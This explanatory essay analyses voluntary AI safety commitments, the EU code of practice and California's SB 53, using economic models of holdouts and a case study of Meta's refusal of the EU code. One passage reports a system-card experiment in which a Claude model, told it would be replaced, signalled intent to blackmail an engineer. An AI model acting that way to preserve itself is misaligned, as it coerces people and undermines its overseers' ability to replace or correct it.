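# AI companies that refuse voluntary safety commitments, and laws that make common practice binding

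## Background: safety pledges, the EU code and transparency laws

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of voluntary safety commitments. These are public promises, usually to a government, that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them. Over the same period, lawmakers have written binding rules that cover much of the same ground, including the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. Supporters of such laws often argue that most leading developers already do what the law requires, so it mainly binds the few whose safety practices fall short of the others'.

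California's legislature put a version of this claim into the statute itself. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it credits the major developers with having "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but adds that "not all developers" report well enough to protect the public. Senator Scott Wiener's office said more directly in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Codifying a practice allows the state to punish companies that depart from it. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the bill on the same ground and also argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs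 to compete. This concern is about companies that already follow the practice, so it would apply even if every developer did.

A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that agree to it, so a holdout, meaning a company that declines to join what its competitors have joined, has no obligations under it. A law binds every company that meets its definitions. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. If most of these companies already follow the practice that a law requires, as supporters claim, the law requires little change from most of them and adds safety at the laggards. If the practice is less common than supporters suppose, either the law requires more than they admit, or its wording is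 loose enough that nearly every company already complies and it changes less than they hope.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

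The White House fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training and needs to run, and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. In the other four commitments, which concern public trust, they promised to label AI-generated content with watermarks or similar signs, report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are fit for, research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and develop AI systems that help with large problems like cancer and climate change.

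Some of these promises are easy to check, and others can hardly be checked. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had kept its word, so they had to break the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators to score the companies. The White House did not set up any way to monitor the companies either. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, this meant that a July signatory that stayed behind the frontier had no obligations for its models. The September version used each company's own best model as the benchmark instead. Both versions were meant to be temporary, since the companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

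Ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the second main pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen signatories. Nine had already signed at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, Elon Musk's xAI, and China's Zhipu AI. Most Chinese developers were "conspicuously absent" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In February 2025 two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

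The Seoul text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates all eight White House promises in a single paragraph. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back under the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This pledge is easier to check than the 2023 one, because outsiders can see whether a company published a framework on time, but each company sets its own thresholds.

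### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. In most frameworks, the company names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a level of each that would call for stronger protection. It then tests its models against those levels. When a model reaches one, the company must tighten security around the model's weights, restrict what users can get from it, or hold the model back until those protections are in place.

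Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards must then be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

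By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and has catalogued the published ones. All twelve describe safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. So even among the companies that publish, common practice (what most leading developers already do and disclose) is more consistent on some points than on others. It also changes over time. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated from September 2023 to 2026. When frameworks are purely voluntary, companies are as free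 to loosen them as to tighten them.

A transparency report describes a single model's uses and limits, and the developer publishes it when the model is released. Companies usually call it a model card or system card. Under SB 53, such a card counts as the report if it contains the required items. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

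*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites an experiment described in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4. Researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model signalled an intent to blackmail the engineer. Few people outside the company would have known this without the card. The committee also noted that because each developer decides what its cards contain, they differ so much in depth that some models can look safer than others merely because their makers disclosed less.

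### The EU code and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, which people often confuse with the voluntary code that accompanies it. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises.

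The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is one way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to all providers and correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models. It is by far the most demanding. Signatories must write a safety framework, set measurable risk tiers with a margin for error, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

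The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission's *General FAQ* adds that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the matters that chapter covers, and must still meet its legal duties and prove compliance in another way. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta refused to sign. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to enforce them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

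### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law, SB 53, was Senator Wiener's second attempt. His first bill, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers of the costliest models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" and that the bill lacked an empirical basis, though he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted". He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and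 Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections under the motto "trust, but verify". According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Wiener's office reworked SB 53 to "more closely align" with the report.

Legislators made more cuts to the bill before the final vote. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for the state. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

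*Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI frameworks, found that the most ambitious state bills failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. If SB 53 is close to what leading companies already did, that is probably partly because legislators trimmed it until it was. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 have a similar core, but Illinois kept the mandatory outside evaluation that California had dropped.

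### Refusal, partial signature, non-delivery and weak practice

Debates about laggards often conflate four kinds of conduct. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did with the EU code. It may sign only in part, as xAI did by accepting just the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It may sign and then not deliver. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six Seoul signatories that had published no safety framework by the end of 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two more, IBM and Samsung, whose documents were only partial. Or a company may publish a framework and still have weak practices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded all twelve published frameworks, calculated that a company adopting all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the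 median.

A list of signatures is a poor guide to which companies are lagging. Meta turned down the EU code but signed both earlier pledges and published a framework. Mistral AI signed the whole EU code but did not keep its Seoul promise.

A law also affects the four differently. Refusing to sign all or part of a voluntary commitment does not exempt a company from a statute that covers it, and a missing framework becomes a violation that the state can penalise. Weak practice is harder to correct by law. The Assembly committee notes that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a large developer with a thin framework can largely comply by publishing it and following it.

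## Theory: why one holdout matters and what a law can change

A large developer can satisfy SB 53 with a thin framework, so the case for the law depends less on raising standards than on keeping companies to the ones they already have. Its supporters argued for it on that basis. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, made the same level-playing-field argument as Senator Wiener's office. In TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to clash* (2025), the group's Adam Billen said companies already test their models and release model cards, but the bill mattered because some were "starting to skimp".

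Senator Wiener told Lawfare that his work on the subject began with a series of dinners where people from AI companies worried about relying on "non-binding pledges from AI labs to do the right thing". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, he described the new bill as moving away from liability and instead making the companies' voluntary commitments legally enforceable. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic again raised its worry about competition, writing that companies could no longer quietly abandon such commitments.

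These arguments combine three effects. A law can make a laggard adopt a practice, keep the leaders from abandoning it, and attach a penalty to promises that companies could previously break without one. The first effect is easy to see, because the laggard's behavior changes. The second is harder to see, because leaders who keep up a practice might have done so without the law. The third matters only once a company has a reason to break a promise.

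### A model with five companies

A small model shows how stopping the safest companies from weakening their practices can matter more than improving those of the least safe company. The model's numbers are hypothetical.

Five competing companies each decide whether to follow a safety practice, such as testing every model for dangerous capabilities before release and publishing the results. A company that follows the practice benefits from it, for example through fewer accidents and more trust from business customers. Companies A and B value that benefit at 5, C and D at 3.5, and E at 1. The practice costs 3 in staff time and delay, plus 1 for every rival that skips it, because those rivals can release sooner and take business. A company follows the practice if its benefit *b* is at least 3 + *k*, where *k* is the number of rivals that skip it.

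| Company | Benefit | Net gain if all five follow | Net gain once E skips | Net gain once C, D and E skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| C and D | 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | (skip) |
| E | 1 | −2 | (skips) | (skips) |

If all five companies follow the practice, it costs each of them 3. E has a net loss of 2, so it stops. The cost to each of the others rises to 4, more than the practice is worth to C and D, so they stop too. A and B now have three rivals that skip the practice and face a cost of 6 for a benefit of 5, so they also stop. Four of the five companies were better off when everyone followed the practice, but none can restore it alone, because following it alone costs 7.

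Suppose a law adds an expected penalty *p* for skipping, so that a company follows the practice if *b* + *p* is at least 3 + *k*. E follows the practice if the penalty is at least 2. The cost then stays at 3 and the other four continue as before. Compared with what would have happened without it, the law preserves the practice at all five companies. Someone who compared the companies just before and just after the law might conclude that it did very little, because only E changed.

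A weaker penalty can also help. At 0.5, E still skips the practice and accepts the penalty, but C and D no longer gain by doing the same, so the other four companies keep following the practice. Once all five have stopped, though, a penalty of 0.5 changes nothing, since A would compare 5.5 with a cost of 7. The penalty must then exceed 2 before A and B return, followed by C and D and then E. This is a reason to codify a practice while it is still common.

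The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If only one violation in four is discovered, an expected penalty of 2 requires a fine of 8. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that after legislators removed independent audits from SB 53, catching a company would "depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. So any deterrent probably comes mostly from bad publicity and lawsuits. Transformer noted that a court could use a published safety policy to help decide what counts as reasonable care.

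### When one holdout is harmless

Small changes to the numbers stop the chain of departures. Suppose each rival that skips the practice adds only 0.25 to the others' costs. E still drops out, but the cost to C and D rises only to 3.25, so they stay. The same happens if the added cost remains 1 but C and D value the practice at 4.5. In either case, a law would improve only E's conduct, because the other four would follow the practice without it.

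E is also harmless if it puts no competitive pressure on the others, perhaps because its models are much weaker or it sells to different customers. This is true even if E is a conspicuous holdout.

If C and D instead valued the practice at only 2, they would skip it even when everyone else followed it. A and B would then have three rivals that skip it, so they would drop it too. A law would have no common practice to make binding and would have to change what all five companies do.

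The argument that SB 53 keeps safety leaders from cutting back therefore depends on how close the middle companies are to giving up the practice and how much business they lose to a less careful rival. The supporters' statements give no figure for either. Anthropic's claim that companies "could face growing incentives" to cut back is plausible, and Anthropic faces those incentives itself, but the claim is still a prediction.

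### Why companies might disclose without a law

An older economic argument, if it held for AI, would make a disclosure law unnecessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller cannot lie, but he can stay silent or state only a minimum. If he says a box holds at least six, buyers conclude it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples in the box therefore does best to disclose the exact number.

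In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that a salesman who may withhold data about his product but cannot misreport them will disclose everything, because the buyer treats anything missing as bad news. Economists call this process unravelling. By the same logic, customers would assume the worst about an AI company that published no system card, so every company except the very worst would publish one.

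Both results depend on conditions that AI companies only partly meet. Grossman assumed that buyers can check a statement at no cost. He contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can easily verify. The release date in a system card is easy to check, but OpenAI's commitment to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize a risk is closer to the doctor's claim.

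In Milgrom's model, the buyer can also tell when the salesman is holding something back. Outsiders usually don't know which tests an AI company has run, so a company that withholds a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. Milgrom suggested extending his model to cover this kind of uncertainty but did not work out the extension. He did show that when the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports only the most favourable items. A long system card could be selective in the same way, even if every statement in it were true.

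Grossman's and Milgrom's models also don't address harm to people other than the buyer. Their buyers care about quality because they will consume the product themselves. Most victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model would not be its customers, and a customer has little reason to pay less for a model because it endangers strangers. Silence about catastrophic risk may therefore cost a company almost nothing, even if everyone interprets it correctly.

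Grossman also distinguished laws against lying from laws that require particular disclosures. Where unravelling works, laws against lying are enough. SB 53 includes both kinds. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires companies to publish certain documents. This helps with the problem of ambiguous silence, because when the law lists what a large developer must publish, outsiders can notice what is missing.

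When buyers cannot verify a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down, Grossman's solution was a full warranty. A seller who offers less reveals doubts about the product. The nearest equivalent for catastrophic risk would be liability for the harm, which would reward a developer for safety that outsiders cannot observe. But SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, according to *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

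### What high compliance would prove

If nearly every company complies with SB 53, supporters may take that as proof that it works. Political scientists had a similar debate about treaties in the 1990s. The "managerial" school observed that states mostly comply with international agreements even when nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states tend to choose treaties they can easily keep.

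They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about as many mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. She doesn't consider that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in these chemicals came before ratification, and Downs and colleagues quote an analysis that concluded the treaty "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish".

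Downs and colleagues also used a model of two countries to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Without a treaty, each country charges a tariff of 100%. As the agreed cuts get larger, the benefit of the treaty grows, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. To hold the countries to a 5% cut, each must be ready to punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern fits the history of trade policy, where enforcement became stronger as agreements became more demanding. It fits arms control less well, because some treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledged this, but they doubted that the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the baseline was the behaviour of a Soviet system that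 no longer existed.

On this view, perfect compliance with SB 53 would be weak evidence of its value, since it was written to match what most companies already did. Depth depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Nobody can observe that, so Downs and colleagues suggested using conduct at the time of signing, or the recent trend, as a substitute. In the five-company model, using conduct at the time of signing would make the law look shallow, because only E changes. Without the law, though, all five would have given up the practice.

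Their point about enforcement is harder to answer, because a light penalty is enough only while the temptation to skip the practice is small. Suppose competition intensifies until each rival that skips adds 2 to the others' costs instead of 1. After E drops out, C and D need an expected penalty of 1.5 to stay, three times as much as before. Anthropic supports the law partly because it expects competition to intensify, but if that happens, a fixed, modest fine may no longer be enough.

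### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, but the company largely decides what the framework promises, so it can choose promises that are easier to keep.

A second example shows when it would do so. A company is choosing between a specific promise, such as completing a named set of tests before every release, and a vague one, such as testing where appropriate. Customers and governments trust the specific promise more, and that extra trust is worth 1 to the company. But there is a one in four chance that circumstances will later lead the company to break the specific promise, whereas nobody could show that it had broken the vague one.

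If the expected penalty for breaking the specific promise is 2, the company loses an average of 0.5 to penalties by making it. That is less than the value of the extra trust, so the company still makes the promise. If the expected penalty is 8, the average loss is 2 and the company chooses the vague wording. The company switches at an expected penalty of 4. In general, the company gains from the specific promise only while the extra trust is worth more than the chance of breaking the promise multiplied by the expected penalty.

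In the five-company model, a larger penalty could only strengthen the practice, because the law defined the practice. When companies write the promises themselves, a larger penalty makes them more likely to keep their promises but less likely to promise much. A purely voluntary framework has the opposite weakness, because companies risk little by making ambitious promises or by breaking them.

Legislators can limit this effect by specifying what a framework must contain, and SB 53 does so by topic. *More on SB 53*, by a critic of AI regulation, lists risk assessment and mitigation, governance, cybersecurity, third-party evaluation and internal use among the required topics. A company therefore cannot leave out cybersecurity, but it can be vague about it. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked that future rules require more detail about tests and mitigations. The company also opposes writing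 particular technical methods into law, because those methods may soon stop making sense. The two positions are compatible, but they leave lawmakers little room, because a law would have to require enough detail to make a promise testable without fixing the method of testing.

Anthropic's arrangements are consistent with this incentive. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Its most ambitious promises can therefore stay outside the document that the law enforces, and those that do have much the same legal status as before. Keeping the documents separate does have an advantage, because a company that had to put everything into one enforceable document might delete the ambitious parts.

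The ban on misleading statements may cover some of what companies say elsewhere, which could discourage them from saying it. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the ban would lead companies to communicate less. The good-faith exception reduces that risk. Unravelling also reduces it somewhat, because a government or business customer that reads frameworks closely can treat vague wording as a bad sign.

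### Whether the floor becomes a ceiling

A common objection to minimum standards is that companies above the minimum will drift down to it. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, with mixed results. In 1979 Leland showed that quality tends to deteriorate when buyers cannot judge it, and that a minimum standard can make people better off in some markets. In a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed about the deterioration but found that even then a standard may or may not be desirable.

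*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) contains the most encouraging result for supporters of a law. In its model, firms compete on both quality and price. When a standard forces the low-quality firms to improve, their products become more like those of the high-quality firms, and price competition gets tougher. The high-quality firms then raise their own quality to differentiate themselves again, even though they already met the standard. If the same holds for AI, a law aimed at companies with weak safety practices could also push those with stronger practices to do more.

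Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. In his model, buyers care about quality but also have a favourite brand or design. The leader recovers the fixed cost of quality through its sales, so when the laggard improves and takes some of those sales, the leader earns less from extra quality and lowers its own. The size of the cut depends on how attached buyers are to their preferred brand. If that attachment is set at 1, the leader lowers its quality by an eighth of the laggard's increase. Within the range Garella considers, the leader's cut is always smaller than the laggard's increase, but the average quality of what people buy can still fall, most likely when the leader has most of the customers.

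Other changes to the assumptions weaken Ronnen's conclusion. McCannon, in *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation*, found that when innovation is uncertain, a standard can lower the expected quality of the best product. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, showed that a mild standard reduces total welfare if firms compete on how much they produce rather than on price. *Minimum quality standard regulation* notes that earlier models assumed perfect compliance, and cites an estimate that 27% of California nursing homes fell short of minimum staffing rules.

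AI companies seem closer to Garella's firms than to Ronnen's, since customers choose between AI models partly for their style, their speed or the products around them. But both economic models assume that buyers value quality for their own benefit, and, as with disclosure, that assumption fits protection against catastrophe poorly. If leaders take precautions mainly because of their own beliefs or their fear of a disaster, a rival's improvement gives them little reason to cut back. It might even make it easier for them to continue, as it does for C and D in the five-company model. The theory shows that a minimum standard can lead the leaders to reduce their precautions, but gives little reason to think it must.

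Legislation can create a ceiling more directly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* expects SB 53 to act as a national standard in practice, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state. If Congress adopted the same rules and barred states from requiring more, those rules would also be a ceiling on state law, though companies could still do more voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes that outcome, crediting the law with holding developers to their own commitments but arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient".

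California's minimum requirements may also fall behind as AI changes. An earlier draft let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that legislators removed this power and instead directed the state's technology department to make annual recommendations to the legislature. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. It called the 10^26 computing threshold an acceptable starting point but said it might miss some powerful models.

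### Incumbents and rivals' costs

Safety rules may also protect established companies from new ones. Writing a framework and assessing risks costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's budget. *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) also showed, in theory, that a minimum standard can enable one firm to drive out another.

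SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its revenue threshold spares smaller companies the heaviest duties. But the threshold also weakens the argument about a level playing field. If company E in the model falls below the threshold, it faces no penalty. An expected penalty of 0.5 on C and D would still keep them from dropping out, but each would lose 0.5 by following a practice that E can skip. A higher threshold reduces the burden on newcomers but makes the law more likely to miss the holdout that matters.

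Brookings reports a related concern that companies might train models just below the computing threshold or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to stay under the revenue threshold. It is uncertain whether a low-revenue holdout would put much pressure on the leaders. A small company with few customers probably wouldn't, but a well-funded one could release a strong model before it had much revenue.

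The last objection is that leading companies support regulation because it raises their rivals' costs. A law that requires what they already do adds little to their own costs and a great deal to the laggard's. Supporters call this same effect levelling the playing field. The fairer description depends on whether the practice is worth its cost to the public. A useful test before release should not become suspect because some companies already run it. An expensive formality would be hard to defend even if every leading company had adopted it. Leland's finding that an industry is likely to set its own standards too high gives some reason for suspicion.

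The pattern of support for SB 53 doesn't fit this objection well. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Meta, OpenAI and Google warned that state AI laws would burden companies too much, and pushed for federal legislation to block such laws. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which is consistent with wanting to burden rivals but also with its stated reasons. If the bill had offered the leading companies an easy advantage, more of them would presumably have supported it.

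Puller (2006), who studied how firms use innovation to influence regulation, offers a reason they might not. A firm that shows a higher standard is achievable may gain if the regulator imposes it on competitors, but the firm also risks stricter rules for itself, an effect Puller calls the "ratchet". An AI company that publishes an ambitious framework takes the same risk, because a legislature can later make the framework's contents compulsory.

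Leaders may also try to keep the eventual standard low. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) models a high-quality firm that commits to a quality level before the regulator acts. In the model, this leads the regulator to choose a weaker standard, and the public ends up worse off. AI companies published their frameworks before California wrote its law, and the law stayed close to them. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company can rewrite its framework, while the firm in the model cannot go back on its choice. But it suggests that common practice is a doubtful guide to how strict a law should be, because the companies that shape the practice may expect lawmakers to copy it.

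## Case reports: companies that declined, signed in part or did not deliver

Several companies have refused one pledge and signed the next, which makes them harder to classify than the holdout in the five-company model, which skips the practice. Meta's refusal of the EU code is the most informative case, because the law behind the code still applied to Meta.

### Meta's refusal of the EU code

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, in a statement by Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer. The Commission had published the code eight days earlier, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would take effect two weeks later. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes Kaplan as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said Meta would not sign because the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties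 for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with European companies that had criticised the rules, and said the "over-reach" would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the businesses that build on it.

Meta could have signed only part of the code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that the company refused even after the Commission had clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. A company that objected only to the copyright rules, for example, could have signed the chapters on transparency and safety. Kaplan named no specific chapter or measure, so readers can judge his reasons only by comparing the code with the Act.

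### Did the code create legal uncertainty?

The code partly supports Kaplan's first reason. Its statement of objectives states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The copyright chapter leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts, so a company could follow every measure and still lose a lawsuit. Many measures also depend on words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", which a company and a regulator may read differently.

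The timing of Meta's refusal added to the uncertainty. The code had no official standing yet. Kroet reports that the member states and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, still had to approve it, and that the Commission published further guidance on the Act's rules the same Friday Meta refused.

A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act, which is vaguer. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The code at least describes steps that the Commission has agreed to accept as a way of showing compliance.

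Part of the uncertainty was also resolved quickly. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the Commission's approval on 1 August, two weeks after Meta's announcement. The European Commission set no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. It also told companies it would presume good faith if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. When the Commission updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so signing in 2025 did not commit a company to later versions. Meta could have waited for the approval, signed in August and withdrawn if the arrangement went badly. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories.

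A narrower version of the argument still holds. A signatory has to satisfy both the Act and the code, and the Commission checks its conduct first against the code, which is more detailed. The company may therefore have to explain why it missed a deadline that appears only in the code. Whether that is worse than having no agreed standard probably depends on how much the company trusts the regulator.

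### Did the code go beyond the Act?

The second reason is partly right. The table compares several of the code's measures with the nearest duty in the Act.

| Matter | AI Act | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | The same, normally with independent outside evaluators as well |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | Make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
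| Copyright holders' opt-outs | Identify and respect them, using state-of-the-art technology | Obey robots.txt files and other common machine-readable signals |
| Outputs that infringe copyright | No explicit duty | Build technical safeguards against them |
| Copyright complaints | No explicit duty | Name a contact and handle complaints |
| Questions from businesses that build on the model | Supply documentation and keep it current | Also answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days |

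Outside evaluation is the example that best supports Kaplan. Article 55 requires testing but does not specify who must do it, and the Act's preamble mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives. The code normally requires outside evaluators, except when a model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The code's measures on infringing outputs and on complaints also have no direct counterpart in the Act. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with copyright law and specifically mentions the opt-outs.

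The incident deadlines do not fit that description well. The Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and someone has to decide how long "undue delay" is. A company could argue that two days is too short for a failure of critical infrastructure, but it would be disputing only the length of the deadline. Similarly, robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated programs should leave alone, is one obvious way to recognise an opt-out that the Act already protects.

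The code therefore goes beyond the explicit text of the Act in some places, though "far beyond the scope" is too strong for most of it. The larger additions are outside evaluation, in the safety chapter, and the measures on outputs and complaints, in the copyright chapter. The transparency chapter mostly supplies a form and some deadlines for documentation that Article 53 already requires. Meta could have signed that chapter without taking on any of the larger additions, so Kaplan's second reason doesn't explain why it rejected all three.

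### What refusal costs

According to the European Commission's answers to companies, a provider that wants to prove compliance without the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet each legal duty, "for instance" through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models so that the Commission can evaluate them, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. These requests can come at any point in a model's life and may cover later modifications.

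Suppose a company that declined to sign tests its models only with its own staff. Its gap analysis would list outside evaluation as a difference, and the company would have to argue that its internal tests are good enough to satisfy Article 55. If the AI Office agreed, the company would have avoided a measure that the Act doesn't explicitly require. If the AI Office had doubts, it could ask for access and test the model itself, and the company would then face outside evaluation by an evaluator it did not choose.

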